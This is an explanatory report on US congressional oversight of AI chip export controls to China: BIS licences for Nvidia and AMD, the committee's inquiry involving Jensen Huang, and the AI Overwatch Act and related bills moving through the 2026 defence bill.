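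The committee said that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated as "low" the risk that the chips would be diverted to someone other than the approved buyer. It also said that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling fronts. Mast did not say whether BIS had approved sales to those firms.

Commerce defended its policy by pointing to the January rule, which it said "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. AMD said it complied with the law. Meeks agreed with the Republican chairman on the substance, saying BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny".

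BIS had tightened a different rule three days before the release. Inquisitr reports that the bureau moved to stop Chinese companies from leasing Nvidia computing power in third countries, the gap that Lawler's remote access bill addressed. BIS said the Treasury and the White House National Security Council had directed the change, which makes it hard to credit the committee, although congressional pressure over smuggling was growing at the time.

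### The Nvidia inquiry and the limits of oversight

By then the committee was investigating Nvidia as well as BIS. On 17 November Mast wrote to Kessler demanding information on chip smuggling and on export licences connected with the company Megaspeed, according to the committee. The same day, the committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026) announced that Huang, who leads Nvidia, and the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, had voluntarily agreed to interviews. The committee shared the interviews with the House Intelligence Committee and the select committee on China.

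Huang answered questions under oath on 1 December. In House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Meeks said Huang now accepted that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied. Meeks also asked why the administration hadn't vetted H200 applications more carefully or adopted new rules against smuggling. Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar published the transcript three days later (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). The transcript is 253 pages long, and the committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026).

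The interviews also covered the government's 25 percent share of H200 sales. ABC News' *'This is only the beginning'* (2026) reports that, according to Meeks, Teter rejected an initial proposal as "illegal and unconstitutional", and officials then put the charge into a regulation. The committee hadn't released Teter's transcript, so this account rests on Meeks's word. Huang maintained that the charge was a regulation, not a revenue-sharing agreement.

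The committee cannot approve, refuse or cancel a licence. Members who object to a licensing decision can only question officials, publish records or try to change the law. Records can also be published late. The released records gave the status of shipments as of 11 May, so they were six months old when the public saw them. By then Nvidia had reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from sales of the H200 and related chips in China, and had stopped the shipments.

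The committee also depends on BIS to hand over complete records promptly. The information clause requires BIS to provide them but sets no deadline or penalty. The committee can issue a subpoena if BIS refuses, but enforcing one against the executive branch can take years in court, and a chairman may hesitate to start that fight with a president of the same party.

Other committees also investigate export controls. The select committee on China can hold hearings and publish findings but can't report bills. Because it lacks legislative jurisdiction over export controls, it may not count as a committee "of appropriate jurisdiction" under the information clause. That gives it a reason to work with Foreign Affairs, as it did on the Huang interview. Senate Banking has the same rights under ECRA as Foreign Affairs, so it doesn't need the House committee's help. It heard from Huang in public on 3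 December, the day before the House committees released the transcript of their interview with him.

Meeks, who is due to become chairman in January 2027, told ABC News that he would continue the inquiry and that Huang had agreed to make Nvidia's employees and records available. Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 for a bill to require licences for certain chips, according to Roll Call (2026). In December, the two House panels called for an export control law by the end of the year.

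## Turning a chip export bill into law

The committee needs a statute to limit what BIS may license. Enacting one requires majorities in both chambers and either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The committee's main attempt is the AI Overwatch Act, which Mast introduced in December 2025 as H.R. 6875. A year later it was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, though apparently neither chamber had voted on it separately.

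### The January markup

The committee took up the bill on 21 January 2026, a week after its hearing on the H200 rule. The bill had 15 cosponsors, all Republicans, including the chairmen of the House Intelligence Committee and the select committee on China. Mast replaced the original text with a version he had negotiated with Meeks and that drew partly on "technical assistance" from the administration. According to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026), the agreement added a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China.

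The vote was 42 to 2. Two Republicans, Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, voted no without explaining why at the meeting, and a third, Darrell Issa of California, voted present. Issa thought the bill would turn Congress into a regulator and said "Congress is not a good regulator". He wanted the congressional review moved to the start of the licence application so that it wouldn't delay production.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a social media post arguing that it would handicap President Trump's ability to position the United States against China. Mast answered that he was supporting the limits Trump already had in place, though he openly disagreed with Sacks about selling the H200.

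Meeks had introduced his own, stricter bill to prohibit H200 sales to China outright, but the committee hadn't marked it up. Republicans were willing to limit the President's discretion over chips, but not to condemn how he had used it. Roll Call reported that the committee rejected, along party lines, an amendment declaring that H200 sales to China endanger national security.

### Which exports the bill would restrict

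Mast filed a detailed version in June 2026 as an amendment to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) would add a section to ECRA that divides data-centre chips into two tiers.

The lower tier starts at 4,800 on the measure of computing power that BIS used in 2022, with lower thresholds for chips that have more computing power per unit of area. It also includes chips with very fast memory or connections. The H200, at nearly 16,000, falls into this tier. BIS could license these chips for China only after notifying Congress.

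BIS would have to refuse every licence for chips in the upper tier, which starts at a score of 21,000 and includes Blackwell chips. The same ban would apply to any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that scored 4,800 or more. Nvidia therefore couldn't avoid the ban by designing a new chip for China that scored just below 21,000, the way it designed the A800 to fall below an earlier threshold.

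The restrictions would cover China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Secretary of State could add other countries that are under a US arms embargo. The restrictions would also depend on who owns the buyer, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company would need a licence just as its parent would.

The amendment would cancel existing licences for these buyers, including the approvals Mast disclosed in November. BIS would then have to refuse all new applications until 14 days after Commerce sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration that wanted to resume sales could end the freeze by submitting the strategy quickly.

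The bill would let American companies send chips to many friendlier countries without some of the licences they now need, if the companies met security standards and kept most of their computing power in the United States. Supporters argued that this would help American firms sell to allies.

### Thirty days to block a licence

At least 30 days before approving a lower-tier chip for one of the listed countries, BIS would have to send Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking the application and the proposed licence. The submission would identify the buyer and the number of chips. BIS would also have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support the country's military or intelligence services, and explain its analysis. The notice period would be 60 days for submissions made between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress usually takes a recess.

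During the review, Congress could block the licence by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, which needs the President's signature or a veto override. Mast modelled this process on arms sales, which Congress has reviewed since 1976, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026).

The record on arms sales suggests that the resolution would rarely stop anything, since Congress has apparently never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution. Congress could originally block a sale by a vote of both chambers that the President couldn't veto. After the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983 that such vetoes by Congress were unconstitutional, Congress changed the arms law to require a joint resolution. In 1986 both chambers voted against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia, but President Reagan vetoed the resolution and the Senate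 fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override any.

The check in Mast's June text looks even weaker than the one on arms sales. The June text lacks the special procedures in arms export law that help members bring a disapproval resolution to a vote, so party leaders could let the 30 days pass without one. The resolution would also have to become law within those 30 days. A President normally has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, and a President who took that long would leave Congress less than three weeks to pass the resolution and almost no time to override a veto.

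Advance notice could still change some decisions. Reagan won the final vote on the 1986 sale, but he had already removed Stinger missiles from it in response to opposition in Congress. The committee would also learn about a licence before BIS issued it, instead of publishing the details six months later. An official might hesitate to sign the certification for Tencent or another company on the Pentagon's list.

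The ban on upper-tier chips is much stronger because it doesn't depend on a later vote. A President who wanted to allow Blackwell sales would need Congress to change the law or BIS to change the technical thresholds. BIS couldn't change the thresholds until 24 months after submitting the strategy, and would then need the support of a majority of the agencies that review licences.

### Three related bills

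The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require a way of detecting when an exported chip has been diverted. The Senate version, from Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, would require location tracking for advanced chips and make exporters report diversion or tampering. Foreign Affairs approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, had already filed a version as a defence bill amendment in August 2025. That text, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), argued that better detection of smuggling could let the government relax other export rules. In September, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI replied that the requirement would reinforce a perception that American technology "cannot be trusted", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The objection has some force, because foreign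 customers would be buying hardware that reports its location at the US government's insistence. But Nvidia weakened it at the end of November by saying that cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its own processor-tracking software. Days later Huang acknowledged the smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee.

**The Remote Access Security Act**, Lawler's bill, would let Commerce control a Chinese company's use of chips in a foreign data centre. Location tracking doesn't address this use because the chip stays where the exporter sent it. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but Senate Banking didn't send it to the floor. On 16 November BIS moved to restrict the practice by regulation. By then Chinese AI companies had been trying to rent more Nvidia computing power abroad because they expected tighter rules, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips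 in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The new rule makes the bill less urgent, but the bill is still useful because BIS can withdraw a rule, as it did with the limits on model weights, and a company could argue that renting computing time isn't an export under current law. By December negotiators had added remote access language, backed by Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, to the AI Overwatch Act.

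The MATCH Act would have Commerce and State press allied governments to adopt export controls on chipmaking machines similar to American ones. If an ally didn't, the United States would apply its own licensing rules to that country's companies. The main targets are ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Foreign Affairs approved the House version, H.R. 8170, by 36 votes to 8 in April. The Dutch government objected on ASML's behalf, and American industry groups argued that the bill would undermine diplomacy with allies. Supporters can answer that controls on American equipment achieve less if China buys the same kind of machine elsewhere. Negotiators later gave allies 150 days to act and softened the servicing terms so that ASML could repair restricted machines in China with American permission.

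### Agreement inside the committee

On 22 April 2026 the committee approved all 22 measures before it, most of them on export controls. Ten passed with no votes against, and Democrats sponsored seven of the 22. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) lists unanimous votes for higher civil penalties, a ten-year limit for prosecuting violations, faster decisions on the Entity List, and Meeks's bill to speed up licensing. Members also voted 43 to 0 for a bill against foreign adversaries that extract key technical features from closed American AI models.

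Members agreed most on giving BIS better tools. The committee voted 41 to 3 for more export control officers abroad and 39 to 5 for new computer systems for the bureau. Members divided more over who should make policy. A bill letting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy propose export rules to a senior review board passed by only 25 to 19. The MATCH Act, which risks a dispute with allies, also drew more opposition than most bills, passing 36 to 8. These are still large majorities for a committee of this size, but a committee vote does not guarantee a bill time on the House floor.

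### Where bills stall

Majority Leader Steve Scalise largely controls the House schedule, and as of January he hadn't taken a position on the AI Overwatch Act. A bill with wide support can pass under a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds vote. Otherwise, the House usually has to adopt a resolution from the Rules Committee setting the terms of debate before it can take up the bill. The committee works with the majority leadership to decide which amendments members may offer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule*. Mast could therefore draft a chip amendment but couldn't guarantee it a vote.

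A chip bill next goes to the Senate Banking Committee, which also handles bank regulation and housing. Its chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, didn't publicly support the chip bills until 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Warren, the ranking member, backed them and had argued that Congress should set chip policy by law instead of leaving it to talks between the administration and China.

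Sponsors often try to avoid both obstacles by attaching their bills to the annual defence bill, or NDAA, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. But the Armed Services committees and party leaders then control the text. Each chamber normally passes its own version, and negotiators write a final one. Even if one chamber has approved a provision, the negotiators can drop it without a public vote.

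Negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act this way in December 2025. The act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. It had supporters in both parties, and the Senate had included it in the defence bill it passed that October, but Nvidia and the White House opposed it. Its support would have made it hard to defeat in an open vote, but its opponents only had to persuade the negotiators writing the final text. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who sponsored the act, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it.

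### The 2026 defence bill

The House had trouble passing its own defence bill in 2026. On 30 June it rejected the resolution setting the terms of debate by 198 to 224, according to Legilist (2026). In July Republican leaders returned with a plan to merge the bill with a disputed measure on voter eligibility, and it passed on 22 July by 216 to 212. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) doesn't mention chips among the amendments the House adopted.

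The AI Overwatch Act made more progress in the Senate. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that in mid-July Banks, who sponsored the Senate version, got it included in that chamber's defence bill. The defence bill also included the Chip Security and MATCH Acts. China's government said such measures would disrupt global semiconductor supply chains.

The three bills were part of a manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of the defence bill had agreed to add. The package could take effect only if the defence bill advanced, and Senate Democrats were blocking that bill because they opposed the war with Iran and the growth in military spending. In September the party's leaders demanded votes on the chip bills during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The White House replied that the Trump administration had "implemented the most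 rigorous export control regime in modern history".

The politics changed in November, when Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that Congress was developing a consensus for limiting chip exports to China. Nvidia's public position had also changed by the Senate hearing on 3 December. Banks told Huang, who had returned as chief executive, that he was now claiming to support a bill Nvidia had lobbied against. Huang said he didn't recall the comment.

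Scott approved adding all three measures to the defence bill that day. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes him as the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed. The version described there would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, compared with two years in the committee's January agreement. It would also keep a 30-day period in which Congress could block other licences. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

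Trump could veto the whole defence bill, but not the chip provisions alone. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign because he wants the military spending. That may be too confident, because Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, although Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass as high as 65 percent. The removal of the GAIN AI Act a year earlier is a good reason not to put the chance much higher before the text is public.

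### The change of Congress

The current Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law or reached the President by then dies. That would include the measures from the April markup, however many members voted for them. A sponsor would have to reintroduce the bill under a new number, and the committee would have to approve it again. To leave time to override a veto, Congress would need to send Trump the defence bill by about 20 December.

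Democrats won control of the House in the November 2026 election, so Meeks is due to replace Mast as chairman and will decide which bills get a markup. His December 2025 proposal to ban H200 sales is stricter than the AI Overwatch Act, and he could bring it up early in 2027. The proposal would still need action by the Senate Banking Committee, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
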